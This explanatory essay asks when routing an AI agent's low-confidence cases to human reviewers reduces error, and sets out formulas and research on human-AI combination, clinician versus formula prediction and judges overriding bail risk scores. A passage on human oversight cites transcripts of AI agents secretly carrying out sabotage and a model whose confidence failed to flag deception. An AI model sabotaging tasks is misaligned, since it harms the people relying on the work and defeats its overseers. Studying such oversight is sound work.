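# When does routing an AI agent's hard cases to a human reduce error?

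## When a handover to a human lowers the error rate

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions on a user's behalf, such as answering customers, auditing patient records, checking expense claims or editing code. Many organisations let an agent act alone on the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. Passing a case to a person is usually called escalation. The cases passed on are the escalated set, and the quantity used to select them, often the agent's own stated confidence, is the routing signal.

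Handing an agent's hard cases to a human lowers the error rate only if the person does better than the agent on those particular cases, and cases that are too hard for a machine are often too hard for people as well. The approach is attractive because people's time is scarce, and a good routing signal directs it to the cases where the machine is weakest. It also predates today's agents. Machine learning researchers have worked since about 2018 on "learning to defer", in which a model hands a human expert the cases that are too difficult or too risky for it. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) mentions uses in medicine and vehicle testing.

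### What the person does with the case

An agent that checks expense claims for a large employer might pay or refuse most claims alone and escalate the rest to a clerk. The clerk could decide each escalated claim from the receipts, without seeing the agent's assessment. Alternatively, the clerk could review the agent's proposed answer, such as "refuse, duplicate receipt", and accept or change it. A human decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. The clerk could also have a narrower role, only approving or stopping an action the agent is about to take, such as sending a payment.

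Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles a user can take towards an agent (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and treat the choice among them as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The choice matters because people seem to check more carefully in some roles than in others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single step but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans are more debatable than routine commands, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap. In a separate test, though, a vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or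 more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so the results may overstate how careless people are when the stakes are real.

### The condition

Let c be the share of cases that the agent settles alone and a its accuracy on that share. Let h be the review accuracy, meaning the share of escalated cases that end correctly after the human has dealt with them. The accuracy of the whole system is then

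R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use the same formula to judge whether an agent is fit to deploy. Now suppose nobody escalates anything. The agent answers the hard cases too, with some accuracy e on that set, and the total is c·a + (1 − c)·e. Subtracting this from R gives the gain from escalation:

(1 − c)·(h − e)

Escalation lowers the error rate if h is greater than e and raises it if h is smaller. This condition doesn't include the agent's accuracy on the easy cases or either party's overall average.

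Handing hard cases to a human can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent has 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 hard, and its confidence separates them perfectly.

| Who decides | Right on 800 easy cases | Right on 200 hard cases | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides everything | 768 (96%) | 132 (66%) | 900 |
| Reviewer decides everything | 780 (97.5%) | 120 (60%) | 900 |
| Agent takes easy, reviewer takes hard | 768 | 120 | 888 |
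| Reviewer takes easy, agent takes hard | 780 | 132 | 912 |

The agent and the reviewer both score 90% overall, so comparing their averages doesn't show that escalation will do harm. Escalating the hard cases lowers the number of correct decisions from 900 to 888 and raises the error rate from 10% to 11.2%. The routing signal correctly identifies the cases on which the agent is weakest, but the reviewer is even less accurate on them. Sending the reviewer the easy cases instead would produce fewer errors than either party alone, though it would be impractical because it takes 800 human decisions rather than 200.

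A routing rule should use the difference between the human's and the agent's error rates on each case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, proposed ranking cases by the human's expected error minus the algorithm's and automating from the top of the list. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, instead use confidence levels, handing over a case only if human accuracy at that level is at least as high as the AI's. This is stricter than requiring h > e for the escalated set as a whole, because a set can meet that condition on average and still contain cases that the agent should have kept.

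The trap in the example is a selection effect: the escalated cases differ from the average case, so a reviewer's average accuracy does not show how well the reviewer will do on them. Data from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) show how large this effect can be. The study put questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deceptive AI behaviour to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to lay people from an online panel. On all 952 test questions, the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. On the 122 questions from the subset where the model was least confident, the model scored 37.7%, the majority vote 35.2% and individual people 28.4%. Escalating those questions to the majority vote would therefore have lost about three correct answers, whereas someone who knew only the model's 37.7% and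 the people's overall 49.9% would have expected a gain of about 12 points.

People and the model did not differ significantly in accuracy on the uncertain questions, so the safest reading is that simply handing those questions to people would not have reduced error. The routing signal did pick out questions that were harder for the model than for people. The model's accuracy was 31 points lower on the uncertain questions than on the full set, while the majority vote's was 15 points lower, but that difference was not enough to give people a clear advantage. All the raters were lay people, and experts might have done better on the questions that need specialist knowledge.

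A reviewer's accuracy on the same kind of case can change with the mix of cases they see. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were, apparently because long runs of one answer made them doubt themselves. Routing rules also produce lopsided sets. On a chest X-ray collection whose rarer class made up 3% of the training images, three standard methods set to escalate about a tenth of all cases escalated between 38% and 48% of that class.

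The timing of a handover also matters, because a case can become harder while the agent is handling it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that staff could make up for the agent's technical limits, although this took extra time. They were much less effective once the customer was upset.

But if the agent takes most of the cases, people have more time for the others. Raghu and colleagues studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. Doctors erred on about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm on 4%. Dividing the images between them in the best way lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, partly because the algorithm kept the images it was good at and partly because several doctors could look at each of the rest.

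### Reviewing a proposed answer

When the person sees the agent's answer and can change it, h depends on two habits. The correction rate, k, is the share of the system's wrong answers that the reviewer turns into right ones. The false-override rate, f, is the share of its right answers that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. (Spotting a mistake and replacing it with a different mistake counts towards neither.) Of the answers that reach the reviewer, a share e is right and 1 − e is wrong, so after review

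h = e·(1 − f) + (1 − e)·k

and the gain per escalated case, h − e, is

(1 − e)·k − e·f

Suppose the agent answers the same 200 hard cases with accuracy e = 0.66, and a reviewer fixes 40% of its mistakes. Corrections add 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.136 right answers per case. If the reviewer also spoils a fraction f = 0.15 of the agent's right answers, that removes 0.66 × 0.15 = 0.099, for a net gain of 0.037 per case, or about seven more right answers over the 200. With f = 0.25, the reviewer removes 0.165, for a net loss of 0.029 per case, or about six fewer right answers. The break-even point is just under f = 0.21, so this reviewer reduces error only if they overturn fewer than about one in five of the agent's right answers.

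If the same reviewer checks the easy cases, where e = 0.96, corrections add only 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016 to accuracy. Even at the lower false-override rate of 15%, wrong overrides subtract 0.144. Accuracy therefore falls by 0.128, a net loss of about 102 right answers if all 800 cases are reviewed. That estimate is probably too high, since a real reviewer would presumably override less often on easy cases. But because the agent gets 24 answers right for every one it gets wrong, f would have to stay below 1.7% for review to reduce errors. The strongest reason to route seems to me to be that a good routing signal keeps a fallible reviewer from overriding answers that are nearly all correct.

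The same arithmetic applies when a person decides afresh, with k as the chance that the person is right where the agent would have been wrong and f as the chance of the reverse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides real values from 3,957 questions of the kind that people face when they oversee AI systems. Committees of three lay raters answered 62.5% of them correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. The committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong (k), or 12.7% of all questions. They were wrong on about 24% of the questions that Sonnet got right (f), or 15.5% of all questions. Handing every question to the committees would therefore lower accuracy by 15.5 − 12.7 = 2.8 percentage points, which is the gap between the two overall scores.

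Shi and colleagues also let raters see AI help before answering. With three candidate answers from Sonnet in front of them, the committees' k fell to 20.6% and f to about 16%, and their overall accuracy slipped to 61.7%. Google's Gemini model gave a different kind of help, breaking each question into subtasks and filling in most of them. Here k fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, but f halved, from about 22% to 11%, and the committees finished about a point above Gemini alone. So a drop in corrections does not settle the matter without the other rate. (These are comparisons between conditions, and the study did not establish that the help caused the differences.)

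Agarwal and colleagues point out that a fully rational reviewer who sees the AI's assessment would never do worse than the AI, because they would depart from its answer only on good evidence. Losses occur when reviewers misjudge how much weight to give the AI's answer and their own evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount it even when it is more reliable. A reviewer who accepts everything has k = 0 and f = 0, which leaves the error rate unchanged and wastes the reviewer's time. A reviewer who distrusts the machine too much will catch more of its mistakes, but can push f high enough to make the system worse than the agent alone.

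### Hard for everyone, or hard only for the agent

How much a handover helps depends largely on whether the hard cases are also hard for the reviewer. In the 1,000-case example, the reviewer's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 60% on the 200 hard cases, where the agent's accuracy also fell. If those cases had been hard only for the agent, the reviewer would have got about 195 of them right, and the total correct would have been 963 instead of 888. A blurred receipt is hard for everyone, but two identical taxi fares may be hard only for the agent if the clerk knows that the department was moving between two offices that week.

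The clerk there has private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks, such as those from an interview or a patient's history. Private information is the most obvious reason to expect h > e, and it also bears on which arrangement to choose. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which the machine sees one feature and the expert another, and neither alone does better than a coin toss. No rule for handing cases back and forth can then beat 50%, but a predictor that combines the machine's signal with the expert's feature can. That is an argument for letting the person see the agent's answer. The fall in corrections that Shi and colleagues observed is an argument against it. Which argument matters more probably depends on how much the person knows that the machine does not.

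When people have no information that the AI lacks, both often seem to find the same cases hard. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites screening mammography, where lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were correlated, strongly on a set of forecasting questions and more modestly on a set of social-science studies. Prompting the model to think differently from people did not reliably change this. Doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the eye photographs.

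Human and model errors overlap only partly, however. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, against 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, so a person still adds more to a model than a second model does. Always picking the right source for each question would bring people and Sonnet together to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, routing signal and human–model pairing, even the best routing rule for each one averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in transcripts of AI agents, some of which were secretly carrying out sabotage. People noticed red flags familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage inside routine operations, and escalation relies on this kind of difference. But on the deception questions the model's confidence predicted its correctness no better than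 chance, and when an agent is confidently wrong, the case doesn't reach the person who could have corrected it.

### When errors do not cost the same

So far every error has counted equally. If some errors are worse than others, the right comparison is between expected losses, and escalation can be the better choice even when it produces more mistakes. For example, some planners mind a machine's mistake more than a person's, and Raghu and colleagues account for this by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a weight, λ. Escalation is then better if 1 − h is less than λ·(1 − e). On the 200 hard cases the human error rate is 0.40 and the agent's is 0.34, so escalation adds errors but is still the better choice if λ is above about 1.18.

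More often, some types of error do more harm than others. Let w be the average harm from the mistakes a reviewer removes and v the average harm from those the reviewer introduces. Review reduces total harm if (1 − e)·k·w is greater than e·f·v. The reviewer with k = 0.40 and f = 0.25, who lost about six answers on the hard cases, still reduces total harm if the mistakes removed are on average at least 1.22 times as harmful as the new ones. Human approval of actions usually needs a much larger ratio to reduce harm. Suppose that one command in a hundred is dangerous and that a developer stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones. The developer then blocks about fifteen harmless commands for each dangerous one. This adds far more errors than it removes, but a needless block may waste only a minute, while a deleted database may do much more harm.

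A handover that appears to succeed can also count as a failure, depending on how errors are weighted. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on patient cases in which the AI could withhold the predictions most likely to mislead them. The model averaged 10% accuracy on the withheld predictions and 91% on the others, so the choice of what to withhold was close to ideal. Withholding reduced the harm overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions that patients had (false negatives). Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed pneumonia is compared with a needless treatment.

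Estimating e, k and f requires knowing the right answers, but the decision itself often prevents anyone from learning them. Outcomes that can be observed only after some decisions are called selective labels. For example, a court can observe rearrest before trial only for the defendants it released, and a lender can observe repayment only on the loans it made. Similarly, the expense clerk's employer can count how often the clerk overrides the agent, but when the clerk stops a payment, the employer may never learn whether the claim was genuine.

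## Clinicians compared with formulas, and people combined with AI

Researchers compared people with formulas on the same cases decades before anyone built an AI agent. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published one of the first comparisons in 1928, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. His formula gave each man a 0 or a 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had held a job before, and added up the scores. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares the results with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists. One psychiatrist was correct for 85% of the men predicted to keep to their parole and 30% of those predicted to break it. The other was correct for 80% and 51%, and the formula for 86% and 51%, so the formula at least equalled the better psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction. The psychiatrists could also answer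 "uncertain", which let them skip the men they found hardest, while the formula had to classify everyone.

### Collecting information and combining it

By 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were about twenty such comparisons. Meehl distinguished two parts of a clinician's work, collecting information (for example, by interviewing a patient and noting how the patient behaves) and combining it into a prediction. He compared clinicians and formulas only on combining, asking which predicts better when both have the same information and the question has a short list of possible answers. In the early studies the formula did at least as well every time, even when some of the information came from impressions that clinicians had recorded.

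The same distinction applies to the clerk who reviews expense claims. The clerk can get information the agent lacks by phoning the traveller about a receipt. Just rereading the file means combining the same facts a second time, and Meehl's evidence gives little reason to expect that to help.

Recht argues that formulas beat clinicians in these comparisons almost by definition. If 70% of patients with identical records recover, the best policy for someone who sees only the records is to predict recovery for all of them, which is right 70% of the time. A clinician who senses differences that aren't there, and so predicts recovery for a random 70% of the group, is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. To beat 70%, the clinician needs information that isn't in the records.

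The argument assumes that the formula has the right rate, but often it doesn't, because populations change faster than people update their formulas. Recht notes that medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. A reviewer who has noticed that the population has changed can beat an outdated formula without knowing anything special about the individual case.

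### How often formulas win

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which clinicians and a mechanical procedure made the same predictions. Some studies reported the percentage of correct answers and others a correlation with the outcome, so Grove and colleagues converted the results to a common scale. They counted a gap of 0.1 on that scale as substantial, which in the middle of the range is about 9 or 10 percentage points, such as 50% against 60%.

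On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6–16%. In the analysis that most favoured formulas, nearly half the studies were close to ties, and clinicians did substantially better in only eight. Those eight weren't concentrated in any one field, but in most of them the clinicians had more information than the formula, which fits Recht's argument. However, clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, a standard example of private information. A reviewer's access to an interview therefore doesn't establish that h is greater than e.

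Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compared mental health practitioners with strictly statistical formulas and reached much the same result. In their most stringent sample of 48 comparisons, the formulas were 13% more accurate. According to Recht, 52% of the comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician.

Medical diagnosis looks different. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, throat infections and ankle fractures. A diagnostic prediction rule typically adds up points for a few signs and symptoms. Each study compared a rule with doctors' judgments of the same patients and checked both against a later objective test. The review recorded how many patients each method classified as free of the disease and how many of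 those patients actually had it.

The 31 studies yielded 46 comparisons. The rule missed fewer diagnoses in only two, and in both it also cleared fewer healthy patients. In 36 comparisons the two methods missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in nine of those the rule cleared more healthy patients. The rule missed more diagnoses in the remaining eight.

The reviews probably disagree mainly because Grove and colleagues scored accuracy as a single number, whereas Sanders and colleagues measured missed cases and false alarms separately. Designers may set a rule to flag almost anyone who could have a clot, so that it misses very few. A doctor may want stronger evidence before ordering a scan, without ever stating how much. The rule would then miss fewer clots and the doctor would order fewer needless scans. Which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with a needless scan.

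The doctors also saw real patients in person. Many filled in a structured form during the assessment, which may have improved their judgment. Sanders and colleagues accepted only studies that tested a rule on a different population from the one used to build it, and a formula usually loses some accuracy when applied to a new population. They also relied on significance tests to decide whether two results differed, so they could have classed results from a small study as "similar" despite a real difference.

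Of the 31 studies in the 2015 review, 27 were rated at high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. Some of the flaws favoured the rules, since researchers who applied a rule to old records may have known the true diagnosis. Others favoured the doctors. In some of the ankle studies, doctors knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, so they risked little by saying that a patient didn't need one. A randomised trial in French hospitals, which Sanders and colleagues cite, found the opposite pattern: 79% of patients got an X-ray when doctors applied the ankle rules and 99.6% when emergency doctors decided for themselves. What people say in a study can differ from what they do when they are responsible for the result, and this presumably holds for reviewers of AI systems too. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 randomised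 trials of care with and without such rules, most of them also at high or uncertain risk of bias.

Together, the reviews suggest that formulas have a modest but consistent edge over clinicians when both work from similar information and are scored on the same measure. The edge shrinks, and may disappear, when the clinician has examined the patient and the formula uses only a few items. An AI agent that reads the whole file comes closer to having the clinician's information than a 1950s formula did, because a language model can use interview notes and free text that those formulas could not.

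### Broken legs

Meehl knew that clinicians sometimes notice things that no table contains. In his example, a table predicts that a Professor Glotz will go to the movies on Friday, because Glotz goes on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should override the table, however good its record, because the broken leg is a rare and decisive fact that makes the 90% rate irrelevant.

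Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied in 1989, in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, that clinicians see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that seem to justify overriding a formula. When clinicians are free to change a formula's conclusions, they make more wrong changes than right ones. Dawes and his colleagues suggested that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might gain an advantage, but said that nobody had tested this adequately.

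When the formula is good, a small number of mistaken overrides can undo the gain from correct ones. Suppose the table is right on 900 of 1,000 Fridays, and Glotz has a broken leg on ten of the other 100. An observer who spots all ten adds ten right answers. But if the observer also imagines exceptions on the 990 ordinary Fridays, when Glotz goes to the movies 900 times, each one loses 0.82 of a right answer on average. About a dozen imagined exceptions therefore offset the ten real ones.

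On a yes-or-no question, an override is correct exactly when the formula was wrong, so overrides reduce error only if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. This is the earlier break-even condition in another form, and it is easier to meet on hard cases. To break even when checking a formula that is right 90% of the time, a person must be nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. On the 200 hard cases in the earlier example, the ratio need only be about 1.9. The studies behind Dawes, Faust and Meehl's conclusion did not single out hard cases.

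Meehl also said how to settle the matter for a particular clinician. To one who insists that a case is special, Meehl's answer was "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". The thing to do, in Meehl's view, is to count how often the clinician turns out right on the occasions when the clinician says so, and to ignore the clinician if the table does better on them. An organisation can apply the same test to a reviewer by keeping the agent's original answer each time the reviewer changes it. (The test needs the true outcome, which for some decisions, such as a judge's departure from a risk score, is hard to get.)

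Five of the 46 comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected come close to this test, because they measured a diagnostic rule against doctors who knew its result and could overrule it. In two, the doctors caught diagnoses that the rule alone missed, without clearing noticeably fewer patients. In two others, the doctors missed about as many diagnoses as the rule and cleared fewer healthy patients. The fifth showed no difference in missed diagnoses. Five comparisons are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the doctors don't seem to have consistently done worse than the rule.

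### People who see the AI's answer

Psychologists in Meehl's tradition mostly compared clinicians with formulas, while AI researchers more often show a person the AI's answer and measure how well the two perform together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

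The differences are measured in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores. This puts accuracy on X-rays and error in house-price forecasts on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

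The average combines gains and losses. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, outperforming people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Both differences are medium-sized. The kind of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and a gain when they created something open-ended (+0.19), though that gain was not distinguishable from zero. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

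One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows the split clearly, because the researchers changed only the task and kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the bird images, people who saw the AI's answers must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes per hundred. On the hotel reviews, people introduced four more mistakes per hundred than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, a hypothesis the experiments didn't test separately.

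To tell whether escalation reduces error, we need to compare the combination of human and AI with the AI alone. Where the AI was better than people, the figure of −0.54 is this comparison, and it means that human review raised the error rate. Where people were better, the combination's gain over people alone is an even larger gain over the AI alone. If the same split also held within a set of escalated cases, whether human review reduced error would depend on whether people or the AI were better on that set.

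Later work complicates the 2024 average but does not overturn it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. The losses may have been fading as AI improved, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern as in 2024 when they repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of experiments.

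| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older predictive systems | Generative AI |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

AutoAnalysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but the newer figure of −0.35 uses only the 171 results, from 54 experiments, that include the AI working alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, using a model from another company, found no wrong numbers in its own sample of 30.

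In the 2024 data, people who were better than the AI still gained from seeing its answer, but in the 2026 data, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin only where the AI was better than the people. If the 2026 result holds up, a reviewer who is better than the agent on the escalated cases may gain little from seeing its proposed answer and could do about as well deciding without it. The evidence is thin, since the 2026 comparison is exploratory and the experiments differ in many other ways.

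Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Results tended to be better in those conditions (+0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), but neither number was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without), although the positive figure is again uncertain.

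None of the 74 papers randomized feedback, so these are only correlations. Still, they give some reason to think that an experienced reviewer who learns how cases turned out would do better than the averages suggest. Reviewers at work may not get this feedback. Even an experienced clerk who stops a payment and never learns whether the claim was genuine is in the same position as most of the participants.

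A person and an AI can also work together without either revising the other's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written patient cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. Berger and colleagues also call the benefit of combining independent judgments statistically well documented. Pooling fits Meehl's division of labour, in which people contribute what they notice and a fixed rule combines it. An organisation could do the same with its escalated cases by having the reviewer answer without seeing the agent's answer, then weighing the two with a rule based on past results. This requires a full human decision on every escalated case, which takes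 longer than approving a proposal.

### From all cases to the hard ones

Nearly all of these averages cover every case in a study, so the selection effect can make them misleading about an escalated set. For example, an experiment covering all cases would show a clear loss from using the earlier reviewer, who gained about seven right answers on the hard cases but lost far more on the easy ones.

A positive average can also mislead. In the 1,000-case example, the agent and the reviewer were equally accurate overall. If the reviewer had done slightly better on the easy cases, a study would have recorded the reviewer as the better partner, but escalating the hard cases would still have produced twelve fewer right answers. An organisation therefore can't predict how escalation will affect its hard cases just from knowing whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone.

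Averages over all cases may overstate the harm that human overrides do on hard cases. If an agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability e and a reviewer overturns its answers at random, each override spoils a right answer with probability e and repairs a wrong one with probability 1 − e. The average net loss is 2e − 1 right answers per override, which is 0.92 when the agent is right 96% of the time, 0.32 at 66%, and 0.10 at 55%. Random overrides do much less damage when the agent is close to guessing, so review can be worthwhile there even if the reviewer has only a little information that the agent lacks.

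That reasoning depends on a routing signal that finds the cases where the agent is weak. Reviewers may also override more often on hard cases, since nothing obvious confirms the agent's answer, and many wrong overrides add up even if each does little harm. On questions with many possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one, so overrides correct fewer errors than the formula for yes-or-no questions implies. Some hard cases are also unpredictable. If half the patients with a given record recover and nobody can see why, neither the agent nor the reviewer will do better than 50%, and escalation will take time without changing the error rate.

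Direct evidence on selected cases is scarce in this literature. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people worked with an AI on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. A routing rule might well escalate such examples. The human–AI teams did no better on them than the AI alone, although people might be expected to have an advantage there. Sanders and colleagues called for more analysis of cases in which the doctor is very unsure, where they thought a diagnostic rule might help most. But the cases a doctor is unsure about may not be the ones an agent is unsure about.

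The arrangements in the experiments also differ from escalation. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain over the better partner was 0.22, but the interval is wide, from −0.42 to 0.87, because there were only four results. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results than those without. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments, since the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

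Dividing a task into parts also differs from routing. An employer can have software add up the receipts on every expense claim and a clerk judge whether each trip was necessary, so that each does the part it is good at. Routing by confidence gives the clerk whole claims, including the parts that the software does better. Neither analysis reports a separate result for routing by confidence.

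## Judges and child-welfare workers who override risk scores

American bail courts come close to running Meehl's test for supposed broken legs on a large scale. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many places the judge first sees a recommendation and a score that predicts misconduct before trial, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges can override the recommendation, and many often do. Court records show the recommendation, the judge's decision and, for some defendants, what happened next.

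### How a score becomes a recommendation

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the twelve questions behind the risk score that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013. A defendant gets 7 points for having another case pending, and 2 points each for having no settled local address, a past missed court date and a past misdemeanor conviction. A defendant with all four gets 13 of a possible 24 points, the top of the "moderate risk" band. An earlier felony conviction would add one point and make that defendant "high risk".

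A risk level is a prediction, and someone has to decide how to act on it. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges not set money bail (a sum a defendant must pay to leave jail) for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge may disagree with such a recommendation because they think the defendant is riskier or safer than the score suggests, or because they accept the score but prefer a different cutoff. The judge is claiming to predict better than the formula only in the first case.

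Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 on the arrest score produced a recommendation to detain, which applied to about 16% of cases. The rest came with a recommendation to release, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person. The report also contained facts that the scores left out, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warning from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

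The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

### Outcomes that detention hides

Selective labels prevent a direct comparison of judges with the algorithm. The algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges detained, and we can't observe what those defendants would have done if released. Looking only at released defendants doesn't solve this, because judges chose whom to release. If judges can spot risks that the score misses, the low-scoring defendants they release are safer than low-scoring defendants in general, which makes the algorithm look better than it is.

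Angelova and colleagues first assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have misbehaved. These two extremes only narrow the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to between 0% and 98%.

They narrowed this range by comparing judges. The judges worked rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place got a judge almost at random. Each judge therefore faced a similar mix of defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. If one judge released everyone whose score was at or below some cutoff, misconduct among those defendants would show how the whole low-scoring group behaves when free, including the people whom a stricter judge would have jailed.

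Not every cutoff has a judge who releases everybody below it, so the method approximates one:

1. Take all defendants at or below a given score.
2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The height of the line there estimates the misconduct rate if all of them went free.
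4. Repeat for other cutoffs, and join the results into a curve.

The curve shows the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had decided whom to release, at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%. The estimate is 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. A court that chose whom to release at random would also get 14.7%.

Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They compared a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. This removes the second reason for disagreement, since a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers a stricter cutoff, ties with it. With the release rate fixed, a judge who detains one low-scoring defendant has to release a higher-scoring one instead, and misconduct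 falls only if the detained defendant was the riskier of the two.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

About 90% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm at the same release rate, and the other 10% beat it. On average, the judges' decisions added 2.4 percentage points of misconduct among released defendants, an increase of about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than a random draw would have. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

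The totals show how experienced judges could do worse than chance. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7% with everyone released, then the rate for the 17% in jail would have been only about 9%. On these figures, the people the judges jailed were safer on average than the people they released.

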